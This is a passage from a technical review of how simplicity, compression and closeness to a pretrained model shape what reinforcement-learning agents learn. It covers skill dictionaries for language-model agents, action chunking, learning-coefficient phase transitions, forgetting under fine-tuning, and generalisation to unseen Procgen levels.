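Suppose the records contain 64 equally common trajectories of 12 moves, each made of three routines chosen from a set of four. If the four basic moves are equally common, encoding a trajectory with one skill per move takes 12 × 2 = 24 bits. Using one skill per routine takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits, and using one skill per trajectory also takes 6 bits.

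Counting the dictionary's length would distinguish the last two. At 2 bits per move, spelling out four routines takes 32 bits and spelling out 64 trajectories takes 1,536. LOVE omits this length, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and relies on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. Its fixed number of skills also helps, since a network with 16 skills cannot assign a separate skill to each of 64 trajectories. Training also tended to get stuck on one-step skills even though they compress badly, so LOVE makes each skill last at least three steps during training.

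Agents learned new tasks from fewer samples with LOVE's skills than with skills chosen for accuracy alone, and the method also worked with camera images. LOVE's skills are closed-loop, meaning they respond to the state while they run, whereas several earlier compression methods produced fixed sequences of actions.

### Skill reuse in language-model agents

LOVE compresses behaviour that others have recorded, and an agent then learns with the resulting skills. REUSERL, the 2026 method in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, puts compression into the reward itself. Its agents are language models that act by writing commands. A hand-written set of rules first turns each command into one of a few basic skills. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, there are five: explore, take, transport, transform and deliver. Putting a clean ladle on a countertop becomes

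explore, explore, take, transport, transform, transport, deliver

At every training step, the algorithm builds a dictionary from the successful trajectories:

1. It starts with the basic skills as the only entries.
2. It looks for pairs of entries that often follow each other and proposes the joined pair as a new entry.
3. It accepts the new entry only if the total description length falls, counting both the dictionary and the trajectories.
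4. It repeats this until no merge helps. No entry may exceed four skills.

This greedy search can miss the best dictionary, but on short made-up sequences it came within 0.14% of an exhaustive search that also had to keep every basic skill.

Next, the algorithm finds the smallest number of entries that covers each successful trajectory. It divides this number by the step limit, multiplies the result by a complexity weight of 10 and subtracts the product from the reward of 10 for success. With the basic skills alone, the ladle trajectory needs seven entries and the step limit is 50, so its reward is 8.6. If the dictionary contains "explore, take" and "transport, transform, transport, deliver", three entries are enough and the reward is 9.4.

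The standard training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When every attempt succeeds, plain GRPO provides no training signal because the scores are equal, but REUSERL still favours the attempts with fewer entries.

The most informative comparison is with a plain penalty on the number of steps, which is what REUSERL becomes if its dictionary contains only basic skills. Besides ALFWorld, the tests covered a cooking game and Countdown, in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. The figures are percentages of tasks solved by models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters:

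| Training | ALFWorld, same distribution | ALFWorld, out of distribution | Cooking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| GRPO with step penalty | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| REUSERL | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |
| REUSERL, current batch only | 93.6 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 68.9 |

In ALFWorld, almost all of REUSERL's gain comes from taking fewer steps. It beats the step penalty by one scene out of 140 on the familiar distribution and two out of 134 on the unfamiliar one. An agent can fail in ALFWorld only by running out of steps, so any pressure to waste fewer of them helps.

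The cooking game gives the best evidence for reuse. Some ingredients are already cooked when the agent finds them, and cooking them again burns them, which ends the game. Burnt food accounted for 74% of failures with the step penalty, 21% with plain GRPO and 3% with REUSERL. The researchers found this pattern by looking through failed runs, so it is a post hoc explanation of the result.

With a random mapping from commands to skills, the success rate in Countdown was 75.2%, above plain GRPO but below the step penalty. So the dictionary improves on the step penalty only if its skills are meaningful. REUSERL's lead over the step penalty in Countdown shrank as models grew, from 3.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 3 billion and 1.0 at 7 billion.

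The results depend on which successes enter the dictionary (last row of the table). REUSERL normally adds up to 256 earlier successes to the current batch. Removing them lowered performance on Countdown almost to the level of plain GRPO, but raised the success rate on hard recipes from 9.0% to 18.5%, because easy recipes had filled the dictionary with routines that did not suit the hard ones. The learned prior that made the robot neglect rare kerbs had the same weakness.

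### What the theorem on skill dictionaries bounds

The paper proves a bound that has the form of the Occam bound. For m independent successful trajectories and a dictionary of D bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected code length ≤ average code length in the sample + √[ (D ln 2 + ln(m/δ)) / (2m) ]

where both code lengths are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Occam bound, the quantity on the left was the return. Here it is the description length of future successful trajectories. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, always in the same way, would have an excellent bound.

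The trajectories must also come from one fixed policy, but REUSERL changes the policy after every batch. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not show that the penalty improves generalisation.

Even for description length, the guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. Suppose an ALFWorld dictionary has ten four-skill entries besides the five basic skills, which takes 134 bits. Suppose also that 256 successful trajectories need an average of three entries each. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that future successes will need at most about 25 entries on average, where the maximum possible is 50.

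### Committing to several actions at once

A REUSERL agent reads every new observation, even in the middle of a familiar routine. An agent could instead choose several actions at once, called a chunk, and carry them all out before reading another observation. Chunking lets a robot run on slower hardware, and it limits the bitrate because the agent doesn't use the observations in between.

The simplest chunk repeats a single action, like the action repeats in earlier sections. Every motor's command then stays fixed for the whole chunk, which works badly for long chunks on robots with many joints. Patel and Siegelmann (2025), in *Overcoming Slow Decision Frequencies in Continuous Control*, train an agent to output a different action for each step of the chunk. Their algorithm, Sequence Reinforcement Learning (SRL), builds on soft actor-critic.

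Treating the whole chunk as one large action would be impractical. For a simulated humanoid with 17 motors, 16 actions amount to 272 numbers, and a single score for all of them would not reveal which ones were good. SRL scores every action separately:

1. From a stored state, a recurrent actor network produces a chunk of J actions, one after another.
2. A learned model predicts the states that these actions would lead to.
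3. The critic, which has trained only on real transitions, scores each action in its predicted state.
4. The algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the sum of these scores, with the usual entropy bonus.

After training, the actor works without the model or the critic. SRL limits how often the agent observes its environment, but it doesn't penalise complexity, so the actions in a chunk can be arbitrarily irregular and need a long description.

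Patel and Siegelmann tested each agent at a range of decision frequencies and averaged its performance into a normalised score, where higher is better. They trained SRL with chunks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions, and soft actor-critic (SAC) both with a decision at every step and with repeated actions:

| Task | SAC, decision at every step | SAC, best of four repeat lengths | SRL, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
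| Hopper | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Ant | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Walker2d | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Swimmer | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Ordinary SAC was bound to do badly here because it had never trained for slow decisions. In the middle column, which is a fairer comparison, SRL still scores at least twice as high on the first four tasks. But Patel and Siegelmann report that when an agent can decide at every step, ordinary SAC remains the best choice on every task except Swimmer. Chunking therefore helps only when decisions are slow or observations are hard to obtain.

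An algorithm can produce plans that don't work without feedback. The Generative Planning Method (2022) also has a recurrent actor that outputs several actions, but it uses them to explore. It performed best when it received feedback at every step, and scored 0.04 on three of the four tasks in the comparison.

An alternative is to use SRL's learned model to plan each chunk at run time, with an actor that chooses one action per predicted state. On the humanoid, this scored 0.18 against SRL's 0.46, probably because the model's errors build up from step to step. On the single inverted pendulum, which is much easier to model, planning scored higher, at 0.63 against 0.44.

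### When the world changes in the middle of a chunk

An agent that has committed to a chunk of actions cannot respond to a change until the chunk ends. If the change comes at a random moment, the agent waits half the chunk on average. This delay matters more when time steps are longer. Sixteen actions take 0.13 seconds on Hopper, less than a human reaction time, but 0.8 seconds on HalfCheetah.

The staircase from the section on predictable observations shows what this costs. Its steps alternate between low and high 90% of the time, and after a break the alternation continues from the new height. A robot that looks at every step always lifts its foot correctly. If it looks at one step and then relies on the alternation for the rest of the chunk, a single break puts all the remaining lifts out of phase, until another break happens to correct them:

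| Steps per chunk | Correct lifts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 16 | 65% |

For very long chunks the figure approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

When a machine is unstable, small errors grow until the next observation, even if nothing unexpected happens. This probably explains the poor scores on the inverted double pendulum, where SRL's best result at any chunk length was 0.13. Patel and Siegelmann also ran the agents with random intervals of 1 to 16 steps between observations. Agents with high average scores did well on every task they tested this way except the pendulum. These tests varied the timing of observations, but they did not include changes in the ground or pushes to the robot like those Raffin and colleagues used with their oscillators.

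Skills like LOVE's avoid much of this loss. The agent commits to a skill such as "go to the door", but the skill's policy still reads the state at every step and can steer round an obstacle. This requires the sensors and the network to run all the time. As a compromise, a chunking agent could compare each observation with its model's prediction and drop the rest of the chunk when they differ. It would choose new actions less often, but it would still have to sense at every step and keep the model that SRL can discard after training.

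## Simplicity that comes from the network and the training process

Even without a complexity penalty, a training run can be more likely to produce some policies than others that earn the same return. Part of this bias comes from the network, because random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Another part comes from the training process, which starts at one policy and reaches nearby ones first.

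### Smooth functions before training

One way to call a function simple is to say that slow waves are enough to describe it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, use this idea to score a network architecture before any training:

1. They give the network random weights and two inputs, each ranging from −100 to 100.
2. They compute its output at 90,000 points on a grid, which produces a greyscale picture.
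3. They break the picture down into waves and calculate the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave.
4. They invert this figure and average the result over 100 sets of random weights.

If 80% of a picture's strength is at frequency 1 and 20% is at frequency 10, the average frequency is 2.8 and the score is 0.36. Without the frequency-10 part, the score would be 1.

The SimBa architecture adds three components to a plain network. It rescales each observation by its running mean and variance. Residual connections let the input pass straight through, so each block only adds a correction. Layer normalisation keeps internal signals at a steady size. Lee and colleagues trained SAC agents with these components on the humanoid and dog tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, for a million steps with ten seeds. Residual connections alone added 50 points of return over a plain network,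 layer normalisation alone added 150, and all three components together added 550. In a separate test on three humanoid tasks, enlarging a plain network from 0.1 to 17 million parameters lowered its return, while SimBa's return rose with size.

Across twelve architectures of about 4.5 million parameters each, the simplicity score correlated with return at 0.54. This falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold, and eight of the twelve were partial versions of SimBa, so they are hardly independent. Among the architectures that rescale observations, the correlation was 0.79. Lee and colleagues analyzed these separately because removing rescaling from SimBa raised the simplicity score but lowered the return, contrary to the overall pattern. They suspect that the score does not capture the benefit of rescaling because it uses evenly spread inputs, unlike real observations. This is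 plausible, but it means the score leaves out something that affects performance.

These returns come from the tasks the agents trained on, so a link with the simplicity score is not evidence of generalisation beyond those tasks. It may reflect generalisation within a single task, where the critic has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the replay pool. An agent that updates its networks many times per step often overfits to its earliest data, but SimBa's performance kept improving as the number of updates increased to 16 per step. However, Lee and colleagues also found fewer inactive units in SimBa than in a plain network, so it may just be easier to train.

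It is also unclear whether the policies became simpler. Enlarging the critic generally improved performance, while enlarging the actor tended to reduce it. The critic is used only during training, and a smooth estimate of future return does not imply a smooth policy.

### Polynomial degree between two observations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure trained networks instead, using inputs from the data. Fitting a polynomial to a function of thousands of inputs would take too many terms. They therefore pick two data points, move along the straight line between them and record how the output changes. Along this line the output depends on a single number, so they can fit it with a short sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which Tₖ has degree k. If cₖ is the coefficient of Tₖ,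 the effective degree is

ED = Σ k·|cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of points. Suppose the probability of jumping in a video game follows 0.5T₀ + 0.3T₁ along one line. Its effective degree is 0.3. A small wiggle of 0.1T₃ would double this to 0.6. The ordinary degree would go from 1 to 3 however tiny the wiggle was, which makes it too fragile to use on networks.

Across 27 ways of training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the size of the weights did, and better than two measures of how sharply the loss rises around them. In a small network that memorised examples of division in modular arithmetic before it learned the general rule, effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the validation loss dropped, and then fell.

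Effective degree is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues can also penalise it explicitly in the training loss, rather than rely only on an incidental bias. In their reinforcement learning experiment, they trained PPO agents on 500 levels of each of four Procgen games, for 100 million steps on Fruitbot and 50 million on each of the others. They penalised only the actor, with a weight of 0.01, since a critic may need sharp jumps where the expected return changes suddenly. On unseen levels, the penalised agents reached higher final scores than plain PPO in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper.

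Unlike the SimBa results, these scores measure generalisation. But they are averages over only three seeds, and a higher test score can come from learning the training levels better as well as from a smaller gap between training and test scores.

The penalty also samples very little of the policy. Zhang and colleagues evaluate four points on each line and fit a cubic, which can pass through any four points, so the fit does not capture wiggles between them. Most points on a line between two screenshots are blends of both, which the agent will never encounter in the game. The choice of lines matters. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8% with lines between real images, but lines between images of random pixels gave 87.3%. Effective degree also describes only how actions vary with observations, so it does not measure rhythm or repetition.

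Smoothness does not guarantee that a network uses the right features. When Zhang and colleagues joined each photograph to an easy handwritten digit that revealed the correct label, networks with and without the smoothness penalty relied on the digit. Scrambling the digits cut the accuracy of both to about 48%, roughly chance.

### The local learning coefficient

The Fourier score and effective degree depend on a function's shape, while singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be set. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning.

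Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. Around a set of weights where regret has a local minimum, the nearby weights whose regret is higher by at most ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a policy has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its regret is w₁² + w₂². The weights with regret below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the regret is just w₁², the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Dividing ε by 100 reduces the disc's area to a hundredth but the strip's only to a tenth. A low λ therefore means a relatively large part of the nearby parameter space performs almost equally well. A policy counts as simple under PAC-Bayes bounds for much the same reason.

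The theory describes an idealised learner that does not follow gradients. After n trajectories, it gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × estimated regret). Around a local minimum with regret G, most of this probability lies on weights whose regret is within about 1/n of G. Their share of the space is roughly n^(−λ), so the whole region has a weight of about e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the trade-off:

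n·G + λ·log n

The learner favours the region where this total is lowest. Consider two invented policies, a simple one with a regret of 0.10 and λ = 30, and a complex one with a regret of 0.02 and λ = 130:

| Trajectories (n) | Simple policy | Complex policy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 307 | 918 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,276 | 1,397 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 2,297 | 1,687 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 10,345 | 3,497 | Complex |

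The preference changes abruptly at about 11,700 trajectories. Because the totals are logarithms of probabilities, the odds go from 1,000 to 1 for the simple policy to 1,000 to 1 against it within about 200 trajectories. Elliott and colleagues call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition.

The formula resembles the two-part message of minimum description length, with regret in place of the length of the encoded data. One difference is that the complexity term grows with log n, because more data justifies setting the important weights more precisely.

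The theory also differs from ordinary Bayesian statistics, where the probability of the data determines how much a bad fit counts. Rewards have no such natural scale, so the theory assumes that probability falls exponentially with regret. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave the task unchanged but move the switch in the example from 11,700 trajectories to about 840.

### Three phases in a gridworld

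Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training shows similar jumps. A mouse starts at a random position on an 11-by-11 grid and must reach a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the other episodes. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.98 for each extra step. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that follows them. Since the mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly.

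To estimate λ, they let the weights wander randomly near their current values, with a pull towards low regret, and measured how much the regret rose on average. The figures below come from 25 training runs:

| Phase | Behaviour | Estimated λ, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
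| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase, but between phases it dropped sharply while λ rose sharply. If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have seemed to have the goal of reaching the corner, which is simpler than the goal its designers intended.

In this task, λ ranks the phases in much the same order as the mutual information between state and action would. The actions in phase 1 don't depend on the state, so they carry 0 bits about it. Phase 2 uses two actions, which can carry at most 1 bit, and phase 3 uses four, which can carry at most 2. But λ is a property of the weights rather than the behaviour. Its estimate fell gradually late in phase 3, although the policy hardly changed, because training was simplifying how the weights represented that policy.

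Other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages, so the plateaus alone are weak support for the theory. The jumps in λ are a more specific prediction, and they are unlikely to be a side effect of longer training, since λ fell during phase 3.

Elliott and colleagues call their environment a toy model and their predictions qualitative. Nobody has yet worked out how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent, which can only move through neighbouring weights. Their main theorem also assumes that no trajectory can beat the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy, but randomness can break it, as when a robot on a slippery floor beats the average by luck. For plateaus that are not optimal, such as phases 1 and 2, the theorem needs a further condition that has to be checked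 case by case.

Elliott and colleagues chose this combination of cheese positions and discount factor for the 25 runs because it most often produced two transitions. With the same cheese positions and a discount factor of 0.99, training went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. The training episodes also cover every arrangement of mouse and cheese, so the experiment does not test generalisation to new ones.

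### RL's Razor

The mouse's network started with random weights, so its first policies were crude. A language model already has an elaborate policy when reinforcement learning starts, so any bias towards nearby policies favours that elaborate policy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for diverging from the original model.

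For each task, the experiments compared dozens of models trained with different settings, looking for the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The language model's old abilities were measured on six unrelated benchmarks, including common-sense reasoning and programming. The robot's were opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, performance on old tasks hardly changed as the models mastered new ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but lost much more of the old abilities, most of all in mathematics.

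The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this in a small network that learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58% in the small network, depending on how they measured it.

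The small network also let them separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of distance from the original network. They calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's answers and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the nearby solutions it tends to find, not from the algorithm itself.

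### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a model answers a question with A 30% of the time and B 15% of the time, both correct, and otherwise answers wrongly. The simplest way to improve it is to discard the wrong answers and keep A and B in the same proportion, so that it answers A two thirds of the time and B one third. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that always answers correctly has a smaller KL divergence from the original. The divergence here is log₂(1/0.45) = 1.15 bits, compared with 1.74 bits for always answering A and 2.74 bits for always answering B. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B would push the model towards always answering B, although that policy is no more correct than the other two.

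When the reward is 1 or 0, a policy-gradient update moves the model towards its own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the policy closest to the starting one that always succeeds, provided that the model can represent such a policy and each round of fitting is nearly exact. The proof covers single decisions and families of policies with a geometric property that neural networks generally lack, as the researchers acknowledge. It therefore explains why real training tends to find a nearby policy, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

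The theorem and the forgetting experiments also measure KL divergence in opposite directions. The theorem uses the number of extra bits needed to encode the new model's answers with a code built for the original model. The best predictor of forgetting was the number of extra bits needed to encode the original model's answers with a code built for the new one. In the example, that number is infinite because the new model never gives the wrong answers that the original often gave. Trained networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so their divergence is finite. In the digit experiment, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

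Two differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could explain the result. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data), and it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions. An on-policy algorithm that used only right answers preserved old abilities about as well as one that also used wrong answers. An algorithm that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

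Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data. They compared the two kinds of training on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following, so staying close to the original does not generally depend on that penalty.

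The choice of target alone doesn't easily explain one of their results. They sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that such answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's, so this method should have caused very little forgetting. But it caused much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the new task. A likely reason is that a network trained repeatedly on one fixed sample drifts past the distribution the sample came from, while training on fresh answers keeps correcting the drift. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

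They also give a case in which on-policy training forgets more. Two separate bell curves represented old knowledge and a new task, and the model was a single bell curve that started on the old one. By the time it covered 90% of the new curve, the model had lost 64% of the old one under an imitation-style objective and 70% under an objective like reinforcement learning. The result reversed when the model had two bell curves of its own. It lost 12% of the old curve under imitation, while the objective like reinforcement learning moved the spare curve and left the old one largely intact. Staying close to the starting model therefore protects old abilities only if the model has room to learn the new task separately.

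### When closeness to a pretrained model counts as simplicity

KL divergence from a pretrained model measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the new behaviour to someone who already has that model. A policy close to the pretrained model is therefore simple relative to it. The pretrained model has the same role as the default policy in minimum description length control, except that nothing limits the pretrained model's own complexity.

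Describing the same policy from scratch means describing the whole model, which takes 48 billion bits for 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each. As with any code, a designer can leave these bits out of the Occam bound only if the model was fixed before the training examples for the new task were drawn, and if the pretraining data did not include those examples.

Even with a suitable pretrained model, a small KL divergence between answers does not mean that the change has a short description. Suppose fine-tuning corrects a model's answers to a thousand unrelated questions, and each correction adds 1 bit of KL divergence. A general rule might also correct a thousand answers at 1 bit each, but a list of a thousand exceptions takes far longer to write down than the rule. The threshold rule and the scattered lookup table differed in the same way.

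Staying close to the pretrained policy can also preserve complicated behaviour. If a pretrained robot policy twitches between steps, the nearest policy that completes a new task will probably twitch too, and a steadier gait would be a larger change. RL's Razor would then favour the policy that is more complex by the measures of rhythm and repetition. The experiments support the claim that staying close helps a model keep abilities it already had. They do not show that the model copes better with environments that neither stage of training covered.

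### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

If reinforcement learning altered only a few weights, the change would have a short description. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does, while supervised fine-tuning changes most weights. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparse changes in their models but traced them to the number format. Many language models train in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically but the changes were no longer sparse.

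They also checked whether the changes had low rank, which would make them shorter to write down. A change to a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights normally takes a million numbers to write down, but a change of rank 1 takes only 2,000. Every algorithm they tested produced changes of full rank. A low-rank change might still have worked nearly as well, since a matrix can have full rank even if a few directions account for most of it.

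Even if training changed only a few of the weights, the update would still be too complex for the Occam bound to be useful. If 1% of 3 billion weights changed, just listing which ones would take about 240 million bits, and an allowance of 0.1 would require more than 8 billion training examples. Limiting in advance how many numbers training can adjust is more promising. With 100 adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, the update takes 1,600 bits, and 10,000 independent examples give an allowance of 0.24. This guarantee is useful only if adjusting 100 numbers is enough to learn the task.

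## Tests on unseen environments and cases where simplicity hurts

The robustness tests of RPC, LZ-SAC and TERL disturbed an environment the agent already knew. Testing generalisation requires enough unseen environments to distinguish a general skill from a memorised route. Video games with randomly generated levels provide them.

### Training levels and test levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps. A seed number determines each level, so an experimenter can train the agent on a fixed list of seeds and test it on others. The same generator produces both sets of levels, as the Occam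 bound requires, and the agent does not learn during the test.

The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent had the best test score.

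In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen suite. They varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score, whereas in supervised learning extra data usually makes the training set harder to fit. They suggest that a larger set of levels works as a curriculum, because skills learned on some levels help with others.

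Training scores on a few fixed levels can be misleading. In another experiment, agents played the levels of each game in the same order, moving on when they finished one and starting again when they failed. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

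The Occam bound does not explain why the gap closes at 10,000 levels. With that many levels and 95% confidence, only policies with codes of 284 bits or fewer get an allowance of 0.1, and these networks need far more bits. Larger networks also did better on new levels. Test scores on Procgen rose when the researchers doubled the number of channels in every layer and again when they quadrupled it. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of weights, so counting weights would rank these policies in the wrong order.

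### Regularisation, noise and more levels

A designer with only 500 levels can try the methods that reduce overfitting in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues tested four of them on CoinRun: a penalty on large weights, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network using statistics from each batch of data) and data augmentation (which here covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours). All four helped on new levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the weight penalty, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may address much the same problem.

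Adding randomness improved test scores more than any of these. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped about as much as increasing the reward for keeping the policy's entropy high. This result supports a preference for simple policies only if "simple" means close to random, as it does under a uniform prior.

The natural comparison for all these methods is training on more levels. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels with one trained on an unlimited supply, which it treats as the gold standard.

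The effective-degree penalty of 2026 is a more recent attempt to improve performance on Procgen through simplicity. But its comparison with plain PPO cannot show whether the penalty gives any benefit beyond data augmentation, or how many extra training levels would have produced the same gain.

### Information bottlenecks on observations

Two experiments from 2019 and 2020 tested whether limiting the information an agent takes from its observations helps it in new environments. Both used the fixed-prior bottleneck that RPC later modified. In this bottleneck, the encoder adds noise to its representation, and a coefficient β sets how heavily information is penalized.

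Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, point out that such noise can do damage in reinforcement learning that it does not do in supervised learning. A noisy representation can cause a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees what would have come next. Noise also makes the critic's estimates less reliable. Their remedy is to use the noise selectively:

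1. The agent collects its data with the encoder's noise switched off.
2. The critic uses noise-free representations too.
3. The policy update mixes two gradients, one computed with the noise and one without it.

The first test of this method used a grid world with one, two or three rooms in a row, connected by doors. The layout changed at random in every episode, so the agent rarely saw the same state twice. Across 30 random seeds, agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents with other forms of regularisation solved fewer than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. These figures show that the method helps an agent learn from varied experience, but they do not measure a generalisation gap because the experiment had no separate test set.

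In the CoinRun experiment, Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents in the main comparison used a weight penalty and data augmentation. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the test score, while adding the bottleneck with selective noise raised it significantly, although with only three seeds.

Without the weight penalty and augmentation, the bottleneck sped up learning but did not prevent overfitting, and test scores fell as training went on. Igl and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck helps the agent find general features early but cannot stop it from overfitting later. One would expect this, since limiting the information from observations does not limit what the weights memorise.

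Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics instead of the level layout. They started with β at zero and raised it slowly, so that the agent learned the task before it had to discard information. They trained on narrow ranges and tested on much wider ones:

| Task | What varied | Training range | Test range |
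|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Force of each push | 7 to 13 | 1 to 40 |
| CartPole | Length of the pole | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Density of the torso | 750 to 1,000 | 50 to 2,000 |
| Humanoid | Mass and joint damping, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.55 |

On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the ordinary agent failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, while the agent with the bottleneck handled almost all of them. It scored above 195 out of 200 with poles of length 6.8 and pushes of 160. On HalfCheetah, both agents did worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped at most densities, especially low ones. On the humanoid, the average reward in unseen conditions was about 30% higher with the best value of β.

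These gains depend on choosing β well. As β rose on CartPole, the number of unseen conditions the agent could handle went up and then dropped sharply, because the encoder had begun to discard information the agent needed. Lu and colleagues evaluated the policy at intervals as β increased and reported the best policies they found. If they chose those policies by their performance on the test conditions, as the published plots suggest, part of the gain comes from selection. The ordinary agent trained on the same narrow ranges, so the experiment does not show whether a bottleneck works better than training on wider ranges.

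Lu and colleagues also trained agents on three mazes and then continued training on a fourth. A tight bottleneck roughly halved the time to reach a near-optimal score, and a loose one made little difference. The test measures how quickly the agents adapt, since they kept learning in the new maze.

### When limited training hides part of the task

Most of these methods train an agent to find the best policy for its training levels, in the hope that the policy will also work on new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for new levels may be a different kind of policy.

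In one example, a robot has to feed the otters in a zoo. It can look for them through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better, even though this was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

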